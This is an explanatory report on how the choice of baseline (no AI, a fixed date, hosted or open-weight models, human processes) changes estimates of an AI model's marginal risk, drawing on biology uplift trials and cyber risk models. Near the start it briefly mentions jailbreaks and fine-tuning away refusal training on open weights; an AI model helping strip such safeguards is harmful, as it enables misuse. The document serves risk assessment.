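# Choosing the baseline when judging whether an AI model adds risk

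## Why the verdict depends on the comparison

In AI policy, the marginal risk of a model is the risk it adds to what would exist without it. Developers appeal to marginal risk when deciding whether to release a model, and governments do so when considering whether to restrict one. Calculating it means comparing the risk with the model to the risk in an alternative situation without it. Nobody can observe that alternative, so whoever makes the comparison has to choose it. It might be a world with no modern AI, the world as it stood in 2023, or today's world with every model that anyone can already download. The same model can seem like a serious new danger compared with one of these alternatives and almost no change compared with another.

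### The decision to release a model

The model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. A developer can offer a hosted model by keeping the file on its own servers and letting people use the model through an app or an API, an interface that carries requests from other software. It can instead release an open-weight model by publishing the file, so that anyone may download it and run it on their own or rented machines. The developer can also hold the model back, or give access in stages, starting with vetted researchers.

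The two forms of release differ mainly in how much control the developer has afterwards. The developer of a hosted model can filter requests, watch for misuse, ban accounts and switch the model off. Users do find "jailbreaks", wordings that get around a model's training to refuse, but the developer sees the traffic and can respond. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this. A user can remove the refusal training by fine-tuning, a short further round of training, and pass the altered copy on. Taking the file down from one website does little to stop copies spreading. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single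 party controls. As *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it, "Open-weight AI models come with no undo button". Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that a developer can release a hosted model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public.

Developers still have good reasons to publish weights. Outside researchers can inspect the model, a hospital can run it without sending patient data to anyone, and small firms can build on work they could never pay for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the gap between open-weight models and the best hosted ones at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. So a developer weighing the release of a leading hosted model has to consider that something similar will probably be free to download before long.

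### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk of a harm when the model is in use, whatever else is available. Marginal risk is a difference:

*marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk with the comparator*

The comparator is the specific alternative to the new model, such as an existing open-weight model or internet search alone. The baseline is the risk that would exist with the comparator in place of the new model. Subtracting the baseline from the new model's risk gives the added risk, which Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) write as R(new) − R(baseline) in *MARIA*, a method for assessing AI systems that replace existing processes. A positive result means the new system adds risk, and a negative result means it reduces risk. Their R is a list of quantities, including privacy, fairness, security and cost, so a system can be better than its baseline in one respect and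 worse in another.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the verdict depends on the second term. Suppose people occasionally attempt a serious crime that takes technical skill, and 10% of attempts succeed when the people making them have the new model.

| What people use instead of the new model | Attempts that succeed (invented) | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 8 percentage points |
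| Models available in 2023 | 3% | 7 percentage points |
| A hosted model with safeguards | 4% | 6 percentage points |
| The best open-weight model | 9% | 1 percentage point |

If the developer has promised to hold back any model that adds more than two percentage points to the chance of success, it must hold this one back under the first three comparisons but may release it under the last. The model, the people and the crime are the same in all four rows. Ratios vary just as widely. The new model makes success five times as likely as with no AI, and about 1.1 times as likely as with the best open-weight model.

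The 10% figure can also mislead, because it is the rate for people with access to the model's full ability. If the developer hosts the model behind safeguards that mostly work, the true rate might be nearer 4%. The marginal risk against the best open-weight model would then be negative for anyone who gave up the open model for the hosted one, but in practice nobody would have to give it up. A comparison therefore has to state how people will access the new model as well as what they would use otherwise.

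### The candidate comparators

Six comparators come up in AI practice, and each belongs to a different question.

| Comparator | Question |
|---|---|
| No modern AI: search engines, books, ordinary software | How much has AI, this model included, changed what people can do? |
| A fixed date, such as the models of 2023 | How far has risk moved since a known starting point? |
| The developer's previous model | What does this upgrade add for people who already use the developer's products? |
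| A competitor's hosted model | Could someone who is refused here get the same help from a rival? |
| The best open-weight model | What could people do with this model that they cannot already do with one nobody can withdraw? |
| A human, or the existing process | Does handing this job to AI make it more dangerous than the present way of doing it? |

Most of these appear in a list in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which cites the UK AI Security Institute's tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example of comparing a model with its predecessor. The last row covers two different comparisons. One is between a model and human performance on a task. The other, which Chen and colleagues have in mind, is between a proposed system and the arrangement it would replace. In their example, an organization has two people score every application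 from 1 to 5 on several criteria and calls in a third when the weighted totals differ by, say, a full point. The organization wants to replace one of the two with a language model. The relevant baseline is the pair of human reviewers, including their inconsistencies, because the organization will keep using them if it decides against the change.

For misuse by outsiders, the choice is mostly between a baseline without modern AI and one that includes the AI already available. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call these "pre-AI" and "post-AI" baselines and find that developers don't consistently say which they mean. Their "pre-AI" category is a little loose because it includes 2023-level technology, and capable chatbots were already on the market that year. This report splits that category into a no-AI baseline and a fixed-date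 baseline, and calls the "post-AI" one the current-models baseline.

The term "marginal risk" is also used in a narrower sense. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, uses "marginal risk assessment" to mean a comparison with what is possible in the ecosystem now. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) contrasts this approach with "static historical standards", which are fixed at a date and never adjusted. Under the definition above, both approaches yield a marginal risk and differ only in the comparator. When a company reports "low marginal risk", readers therefore can't tell from the phrase alone whether it means low compared with 2023 or with last month.

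### How the idea entered AI policy

The concept of marginal risk came into AI policy through the dispute over open-weight models. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for a report on the benefits and risks of widely available weights, and EU negotiators were deciding how far to exempt open models from the AI Act. Opponents of open release pointed to papers showing that open models could help with phishing or describe dangerous pathogens. Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others responded in a policy brief that the useful quantity was the marginal risk of open models "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies", as quoted in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024).

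In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues published the full argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. (A foundation model is a large general model that others adapt to many uses.) The 25 authors came from universities, civil society groups and companies, including Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or distribute open models. Their motivating example was biology. A paper showing only that an open model can produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics may be alarming, but it doesn't establish whether the model adds risk, because the same information is on the internet.

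They proposed six steps for any claim that open models make some misuse worse:

1. Identify the threat: name the misuse, who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency work differently.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models. Criminals sent phishing emails long before language models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, which catch many such emails whether a person or a machine wrote them.
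4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, over and above what the second and third steps have established.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the new risk, including with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies against these steps, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and judged the analysis incomplete in six. They marked the fourth step as missing altogether in the studies on spear-phishing, cybersecurity, disinformation and biosecurity. They noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but is insufficient on its own to show that open models had increased the risk to society. A missing measurement is also no evidence that the quantity it would have measured is small.

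Kapoor and colleagues reached different verdicts in two cases. They rated the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long used automated tools for this, defenders could run the same tools on their own systems, and they knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models for it. That rating applied to the models of early 2024 and rested on their stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. They found considerable marginal risk for fake sexual imagery of real people, with documented victims and few plausible defences. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, and one Telegram bot had already produced over 100,000 of them using earlier techniques. Open image models still changed the situation,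 because users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person and non-experts could then run the result on a phone or a laptop. This second finding counts against the common suspicion that the framework exists to excuse every open release.

Kapoor and colleagues also listed limits of the framework. It cannot weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, so it cannot settle a release decision by itself. It covers only known kinds of misuse. It can show that several parties need to act together, as model developers and social media platforms do in the case of fake imagery, but it cannot get them to cooperate.

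Five months later the US government adopted the approach. NTIA had asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332. According to NTIA's *Background* chapter, commenters generally agreed that marginal analysis was the right approach, and the supporting submissions it quotes came from Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla as well as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The agency counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater for open-weight models than for comparable closed ones. It had to be greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from non-AI technology such as search engines. And it had to come from future open-weight models, beyond those already released.

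Requiring a risk to exceed all three baselines is a demanding test, because it amounts to measuring the risk against the highest one. In the invented example, the new open-weight model is six points above the safeguarded hosted model and eight above the no-AI case, but only one above the weights already in circulation. NTIA included the third condition because a restriction cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so it works best on future models. The agency added that this condition mattered most for policies that would limit the availability of weights.

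In July 2024, NTIA concluded that the available evidence did not establish either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It advised the government to monitor the models and be ready to act. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so their results provide a baseline for the next release but little information about the risks of that release. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might therefore arrive only after the model had become available. Two years later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) listed the main quantity, how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones, as still uncertain.

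### Why a difference is easier to measure than a total

If the measurement is so hard, it may seem odd that people favour marginal risk partly on grounds of convenience. The reason is that absolute risk is harder still. In its simplest form, the expected harm from a kind of misuse is a product:

*expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm from each success*

Nobody knows the first factor for rare and secret crimes, and the third is a guess for events that have never happened. Williams and colleagues similarly explain that catastrophic outcomes are rare and depend heavily on context, and that there is little evidence to ground an estimate. Nuclear engineers can draw on decades of records of which components fail and how often, but AI developers who quantify the risk of a catastrophe mostly rely on expert opinion.

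Researchers can approximate the middle factor, unlike the other two, by experiment. They can give one group a model and another group the comparator, set both groups a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, and compare how often each group succeeds. If the number of attempts and the harm per success are the same with the model as with the comparator, they cancel out of the ratio. With the invented figures, the new model leads to ten successes for every nine with the best open-weight model, whether there are fifty attempts a year or five thousand.

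However, calculating the difference, unlike the ratio, requires knowing the other factors. One extra percentage point means 0.5 additional crimes a year if there are 50 attempts, and 50 if there are 5,000. The new model may also change the number of attempts. Suppose 1,000 people a year would try with the open-weight model, which is awkward to set up, and 1,500 would try with the new one because it is easy to use. Successes would then rise from 90 to 150, while a test of success rates would still show a gain of one percentage point, from 9% to 10%. NTIA's chapter on risks and benefits calls quantifying the marginal effects "extremely difficult", even for someone who could predict a model's performance perfectly.

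Chen and colleagues argue for relative measurement using everyday uses of AI. They distinguish four situations in which nobody has the right answers to score a system against. The truth may be unknowable, as when a judge detains a defendant and nobody can learn what that person would have done if released. It may be delayed, as when a supplier's fraud surfaces years later. It may be too expensive to establish for every case, or an organization may decline to collect it because the results would embarrass its staff. In all four, an evaluator can still run the old and new systems on the same inputs to see where they disagree, and sometimes to find that one is more erratic than the other. The comparison doesn't show which system is right when they disagree.

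Some researchers are trying to estimate total risk anyway. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a six-step procedure for quantifying a chain of events, with AI-assisted cyberattacks as its test case. It starts from the premise that tests of what a model can do capture only the source of a risk. An estimate of total risk would be useful because a regulator could compare it with a limit.

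### A small addition to a large total

Other dangerous industries have such limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Both standards apply regardless of how risky other aircraft or plants are.

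If society will tolerate a success rate of at most 5% in the invented example, both the new model, at 10%, and the open-weight model already in circulation, at 9%, exceed the limit. The marginal risk of one percentage point correctly measures what this release would change, but not whether the resulting situation is tolerable. NTIA warned that the presence of equally dangerous systems elsewhere is not a good reason to release another one, and that the risks of both open and closed models need managing.

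The machine-learning researcher David Scott Krueger puts the objection more bluntly in his blog post *marginal risk is bs*. He imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Learning that another laboratory is equally careless would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. The analogy to misuse is imperfect because a second careless laboratory adds nearly as much risk as the first, whereas a criminal who already has one capable model may gain little from another.

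A reader's reply to Krueger is a better illustration, though the reader meant it as a correction. Krueger had estimated that, with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk would be roughly a third to a tenth of the total. The reader assumed that each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, that each has a 10% chance of making such a system safe, and that the first such system decides the outcome. With two developers, the chance of catastrophe is (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9, or 86.4%. With three, it is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or 89.28%. The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total. Krueger accepted the correction. But the arithmetic also supports his main complaint, because the third developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of under three percentage points when the chance of catastrophe is almost 90%.

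How reassuring a small difference is depends on whether anyone has examined the baseline. European transport regulators use a rule called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system may not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This marginal test is sensible where the existing trains have had to satisfy a regulator. Chen and colleagues concede that many baselines have weaker support. They note that people treat an existing process as safe because it has caused no major failure so far, or because nothing better is available, and rarely measure its risk. There is even less evidence of safety for an open-weight model that became the baseline simply because someone uploaded it. And if each small addition of risk is accepted, it becomes part of the baseline for the next model.

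The marginal figure is still useful to the developer in the example. If the developer withholds the model, the success rate stays at 9%, well above the 5% that society is assumed to tolerate. Getting below 5% would take measures outside the release decision, such as better defences against the crime itself, whichever model the criminal uses. Kapoor and colleagues include such defences in their fifth step.

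## Comparing with people who have no AI model

A new AI model usually looks most dangerous when its users are compared with people who have no AI model. Researchers can test this comparison directly with an uplift trial, the kind of experiment sketched in the previous section. They randomly assign volunteers to a group that may use AI models or a control group that may not. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results on the stand-in task.

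In these trials, people with no AI model still have a computer with a search engine. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested how much Claude helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, it gave the control group basic internet resources because it considered the internet the most easily accessible alternative. These trials therefore measure what a model adds for someone who can already look things up.

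Two well-known early trials were both in biology. For OpenAI's *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024), Patwardhan and colleagues asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to work out the steps of creating a biological threat, some with the internet alone and others with GPT-4 as well. Answers were more accurate with GPT-4, by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but these differences were small enough to be chance. Mouton, Lucas and Guest ran a similar exercise at RAND, a US research institute, for *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). Compared with plans written with the internet alone, plans written with one model scored slightly lower and plans written with another scored slightly higher. RAND's participants used the public versions of the models and struggled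 with refusals, so their results partly reflect the safeguards. OpenAI supplied a research version that refused less. Both trials graded written work, so they didn't test whether anyone could carry out the plans.

### A trial in a working laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had beginners work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 adults around Boston with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, was one of three funders and was consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

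An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to the internet group and 77 to the group with large language models (LLMs). Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in talent and motivation, so a large difference in results probably comes from the models. The participants knew which group they were in. To keep everyone else from knowing, two couriers collected the samples under code names, and the staff who judged them received samples from both groups mixed together.

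The internet group could use search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and scientific databases. They could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so nobody could ask a person for help. The researchers also blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. The LLM group had everything the internet group had, plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that catch dangerous requests switched off. Everyone took a four-hour course in using LLMs before learning which group they would join.

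The stand-in for the dangerous task was a set of five exercises resembling the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence:

1. Measure out tiny volumes of liquid accurately.
2. Keep human cells alive and growing through three transfers to fresh dishes.
3. Assemble two specified pieces of circular DNA.
4. Use cells to produce a harmless virus.
5. Measure the amount of RNA in a sample.

The participants received the objective of each exercise but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The researchers announced in advance that the main outcome would be the share of people in each group who completed all of exercises 2 to 4, the core of the process. Fixing the outcome beforehand stops researchers from trying many measures and reporting only the most striking result.

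Four of the 77 people in the LLM group completed the core (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), so the uplift was −1.4 percentage points. The risk ratio, which is the LLM group's success rate divided by the internet group's, was 0.79. If the models made no difference, the LLM group would do at least this well relative to the internet group about 76% of the time.

| Exercise | Difference, LLM minus internet (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
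|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (2 to 4) | −1.4 points (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| 1. Measuring liquids | 4.2 points (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| 2. Growing cells | 13.6 points (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| 3. Assembling DNA | −2.8 points (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| 4. Producing a virus | 6.3 points (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| 5. Measuring RNA | 3.8 points (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

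The 95% interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Every interval in the table includes no effect, meaning a difference of zero or a ratio of one. The exercise that came closest to showing a clear gain was growing cells. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the LLM group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at it, a statistically significant difference. One such result is not very surprising given several exercises and two ways of counting participants, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for the number of comparisons. But the LLM group also finished this exercise about six days sooner, so the gain is probably real.

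### What the null result rules out

The trial does count against a very large effect. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group would complete the core, a gap of 21.6 points. Subject-matter experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group to complete it, a gap of 15 points. The trial's interval extends only to a gain of 6.9 points, so neither predicted gain fits the data.

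The results are consistent with LLMs doubling the success rate. If 6.6% of people like the participants can complete the core with the internet and 13.2% could with LLMs, the gain would be 6.6 points, just inside the interval. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of about that size. They had chosen the number of participants expecting far more people to succeed. Only nine did, so one or two more successes in either group would have changed the ratio a great deal.

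The researchers pooled all five exercises in a statistical model that used the results of each to inform the estimates for the others and allowed for differences in skill between participants. The estimated risk ratio for a typical exercise of this kind was 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that LLMs help at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had fixed in advance. They also divided exercises 2 to 5 into 22 steps. For 21 of these, more of the LLM group than of the internet group reached that step. The models of mid-2025 most likely helped beginners a little, mainly with getting started.

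That conclusion applies to beginners in a stocked laboratory. They didn't have to buy materials, equip a room, or carry the product of one exercise into the next. The trial also didn't cover trained biologists, who can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. Many participants used the models lightly. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph of their work, though the models could interpret images. Hong and colleagues therefore advise against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A determined attacker might work much harder to get useful help from the models.

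A later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), suggests that bad advice, as well as poor bench technique, held the LLM group back. It examined the group's laboratory notebooks and conversations for the DNA exercise, in which participants had to choose the right fragments from a bank of 17, a problem they could solve at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, and only 12 of them finished, so bench work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of which were right. By their last attempt, 27 people were using the wrong combination and four more had the wrong method. Only 29 people could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did, a rate of 41% rather than the 21% implied by the earlier count.

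People who choose the right fragments may also be better with their hands, so better advice might not have brought everyone up to 41%. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. An uplift figure applies only to the models tested, so this one was already out of date when it was published.

### How the outcome measure changes the answer

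Trials carried out entirely at a computer give much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners answered biology questions and wrote code for biological problems, with or without LLMs. The adjusted success rate was about 5% without LLMs and over 17% with them, which is about three and a half times as high. The headline figure, that LLM users were 4.16 times as accurate, is an odds ratio. It compares the two groups' odds of success, meaning the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, and not their success rates. On a set of long virology tasks, the two groups scored about the same.

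A developer could therefore report a large uplift or none for models of the same period by choosing between a quiz and a laboratory trial. A laboratory trial tests something closer to the harm, but it costs more and takes longer. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial, writes in a post for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. While it ran, developers released four new leading models. He proposes running such trials about every six months to check the cheaper tests that developers can repeat for every release. He adds that this works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result. It wouldn't work for open-weight models, because nobody can roll back their release.

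Developers' own trials are quicker and smaller. For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected organizations in April 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, significantly fewer than the internet-only control group, which had only six people. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Comparisons between separate trials also need care. Users of Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer errors on average (5.6) than users of the newer Opus 4.6 (6.6), perhaps because they had four days instead of three.

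Even a precise uplift figure is only one factor in the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the laboratory trial found that LLMs made beginners five times as successful. They associated this result with a doubling of the likelihood that people would cause a disease outbreak. The laboratory exercise does not test most of what a beginner would need to cause an outbreak, including the wish to do so.

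### Estimating the baseline from records and judgement

For crimes that happen often, analysts can estimate a no-AI baseline without an experiment. The research organization SaferAI does this in the third step of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine cyberattack scenarios, including ransomware attacks by groups in the middle of a five-level scale of ability.

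The baseline for each scenario combines estimates of how many groups make that kind of attack, how often each group tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. The chance of success is estimated by dividing the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and giving each step a probability. The baseline figures describe a world with little or no use of AI. They come from security firms' intelligence on attackers and from past cases, and one specialist reviews each baseline. Experts then estimate how each figure would change if attackers had a model with a given score on standard hacking tests.

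Invented figures for a ransomware scenario show the arithmetic.

| | No AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active groups | 100 | 110 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 24 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 6% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $550,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $87 million |

None of the four factors rises by more than 20%, but expected damage rises by 74% because the increases multiply. An uplift trial would detect only the change from 5% to 6%.

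In practice each entry is a range. Murray and colleagues have a computer repeatedly draw values from the ranges and multiply them, which gives a spread of possible damage rather than a single figure. They estimate that the AI available in 2025 raised the expected damage above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, but they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario. For the rest, language models played the part of experts and one person checked for implausible values. Human experts and language models agreed fairly well on probabilities but much less on quantities such as the number of attackers, where the human experts also disagreed most with each other.

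For cybercrime, the baseline is the better-supported half of these comparisons because past attacks leave records, whereas bioterrorism leaves very few. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that the absence of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk, but analysts can learn little from that limit about the intermediate steps in an attack. The cyber records are also becoming less useful as a no-AI baseline because criminals now use AI. An analyst must either rely on older cases, which predate some current defences, or guess how recent attacks would have gone without AI.

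### When the comparator is a person or an existing process

Chen, Ma and colleagues designed MARIA for organizations that want to hand a job to AI. Such an organization can observe its no-AI baseline directly. In their example, two people score applications, and a third is called in when they disagree widely. A trial is simple to set up. Suppose the organization takes 500 past applications and finds that its two reviewers disagreed widely on 100 of them. It then has a language model score the same applications in place of one reviewer, and the number rises to 130. The change would add 30 third reviews per 500 applications, and the organization can work out what they would cost. The trial measures consistency and cost but reveals little about fairness to applicants.

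Developers also compare models with people working without AI, usually to judge how capable the model is. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on a problem in designing RNA sequences that the company Dyno Therapeutics had given to 57 skilled people since 2018. On average the model did better than three-quarters of them at both parts of the problem but did not beat the best person at either. The people were told to spend no more than two to three hours, and the model had two hours. Similar time limits may not make the comparison fair, since a model can try far more in two hours than a person can. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed 115 such comparisons and concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support claims of "superhuman" performance.

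A comparison with a human expert also measures something different from an uplift trial. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The beginners in the laboratory trial could use o3, but their results were still far below an expert's. A model's knowledge is an unreliable guide to how much it helps a person who has to understand its answers and act on them.

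### Keeping AI out of the control group

To create a group without AI in 2025, Hong and colleagues had to supply the laptops and phones and filter the network. An ordinary person searching the web that summer would have seen AI summaries without asking for them. The control group therefore represented someone who deliberately avoids AI, or someone from an earlier period. If the researchers had left the summaries in, they would have measured what a dedicated AI model adds to a web that already contains AI. That comparison would have been more realistic, and the difference between the groups would probably have been smaller.

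Cheating has the same effect. Suppose a share *c* of the control group secretly uses the models and gains as much from them as the LLM group does. Then:

*measured uplift = (1 − c) × true uplift*

If half the control group cheats by using AI, the trial shows half the true uplift. When the model does help, this error always makes it look safer than it is, so a developer has little reason to look for it. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional use of AI for study. Even if those four had used it as much as the LLM group did, the measured uplift would have been only about 5% too small, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. But the count of four depends on participants admitting that they broke the rules, because software recorded what they did on the study's devices but not what they did at home.

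A firewall that blocks AI models doesn't remove what people have already learned from them. Everyone in the internet group had just taken a course in using LLMs, and some had used them before. As more people learn their work with the help of a model, a control group without one will consist of people deprived of their usual tool. They may do better than people did before AI, because they learned some of what they know from a model, or worse, because they never learned to work without one. Either way, their results will be a less accurate estimate of how people would perform if AI had never existed. The websites they consult will also contain more and more text that models wrote.

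The controls in the laboratory trial, who had internet access, also could not ask a friend, email a supplier or post a question, all of which people without AI can do. With such help they might have succeeded more often, which would have reduced the uplift. Hong and colleagues chose the restriction to represent someone learning without outside assistance, perhaps for fear of discovery. The phrase "no AI" does not specify whether such help was allowed, so a published trial has to list exactly what the control group could and could not use.

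### Reconstructing a past year

A fixed-date baseline avoids some of these difficulties by letting people use the AI that existed at a stated time. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic writes that it measures uplift against what people could achieve with tools available in 2023, "when AI models were much less capable". However, the control group in its virology trial had the internet of 2026 and no chatbot. It therefore lacked the capable chatbots available in 2023 and had three more years of published research and online guides. These two differences may roughly cancel out, but nobody has measured either of them.

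A more faithful reconstruction would give the control group a model from 2023. This is easiest with open-weight models, since anyone who kept the weights can still run them. A hosted model is available only as long as its developer keeps it running. Researchers could also restrict web searches to pages archived before a cut-off date. However, today's participants would probably get more out of the old model than people did in 2023, when most users had little practice in getting good answers from a chatbot.

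Another approach is to reuse an old control group. The internet-only participants in the OpenAI and RAND studies record what people could do on those tasks at the time, and a new trial could compare its LLM group with them. The new trial would need the same tasks, time limits and marking standard, and it would lose the benefit of random assignment because the two groups would come from different pools of people. The easiest precaution is to preserve the tasks, the marked answers and a runnable model now for use as a baseline later, since nobody can fully recreate a past year's baseline without such records.

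### The case for measuring it anyway

Only the no-AI baseline shows what AI as a whole has added. In the laboratory trial, the LLM group could switch freely among three companies' models. OpenAI's produced 42% of the text generated, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%, so the result can't be credited to any one developer. That would be a defect in a study meant to settle whether one model should be released. But the result is useful to a government deciding whether laboratories that sell synthetic DNA should check their customers more carefully, because the government needs to know how many more people can now do dangerous work, whichever company's model they use.

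Because this baseline contains no AI, it also does not change when a competitor releases a new model. In the previous section's hypothetical example, the success rate with the new model is eight percentage points higher than with no AI, and seven of those points came from earlier releases. A developer or regulator who looks only at the one point added by the new model would miss the fivefold rise in the success rate.

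The control group also shows how much beginners can do without an AI model. Experts disagreed about this before the laboratory trial, and METR's post lists settling part of the dispute among the trial's main achievements. More than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells growing, which biologists had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. Five people completed the whole core sequence using only websites and videos. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM.

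## Comparing with open-weight models already released

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer usually wants to know how much risk that model would add, not how much AI as a whole has added. So it compares the model with the best open-weight models already available.

The decision to publish is the developer's last chance to limit misuse, and holding the model back does so only if the models already in circulation would be less useful to a criminal. This is a good argument for using those models as the baseline. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) follow this reasoning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Because OpenAI could do so little about misuse after an open release, they gave more weight than the company had before to "differential harm", the change in harmful ability relative to existing technology.

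The comparison is also cheap. Researchers can download an open-weight model and test it as often as they like without asking its developer.

Developers who want to publish a model also have a self-interested reason to prefer comparing it with the best open-weight model. That model tends to set a high baseline, which makes the new model's marginal risk look small. In the invented example at the start of this report, switching from a no-AI baseline to the best open-weight model cuts the marginal risk from eight percentage points to one.

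### Choosing the models, the date and the tests

A single open-weight model is rarely the best on every test. When OpenAI tested several on biology, none consistently beat the others. An attacker can download several models and use each for what it does best, so the sensible baseline is the highest open-weight score on each test. A developer who compares against only one rival will set the baseline too low wherever another model is stronger.

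The date of the comparison matters because open-weight models improve quickly. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, gave models 70 narrow hacking tasks with five attempts at each. The open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the strongest hosted models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. The gaps were wider in AISI's 2025 tests. If a developer chooses its comparison models when testing begins and publishes four months later, the list may be a generation of models out of date.

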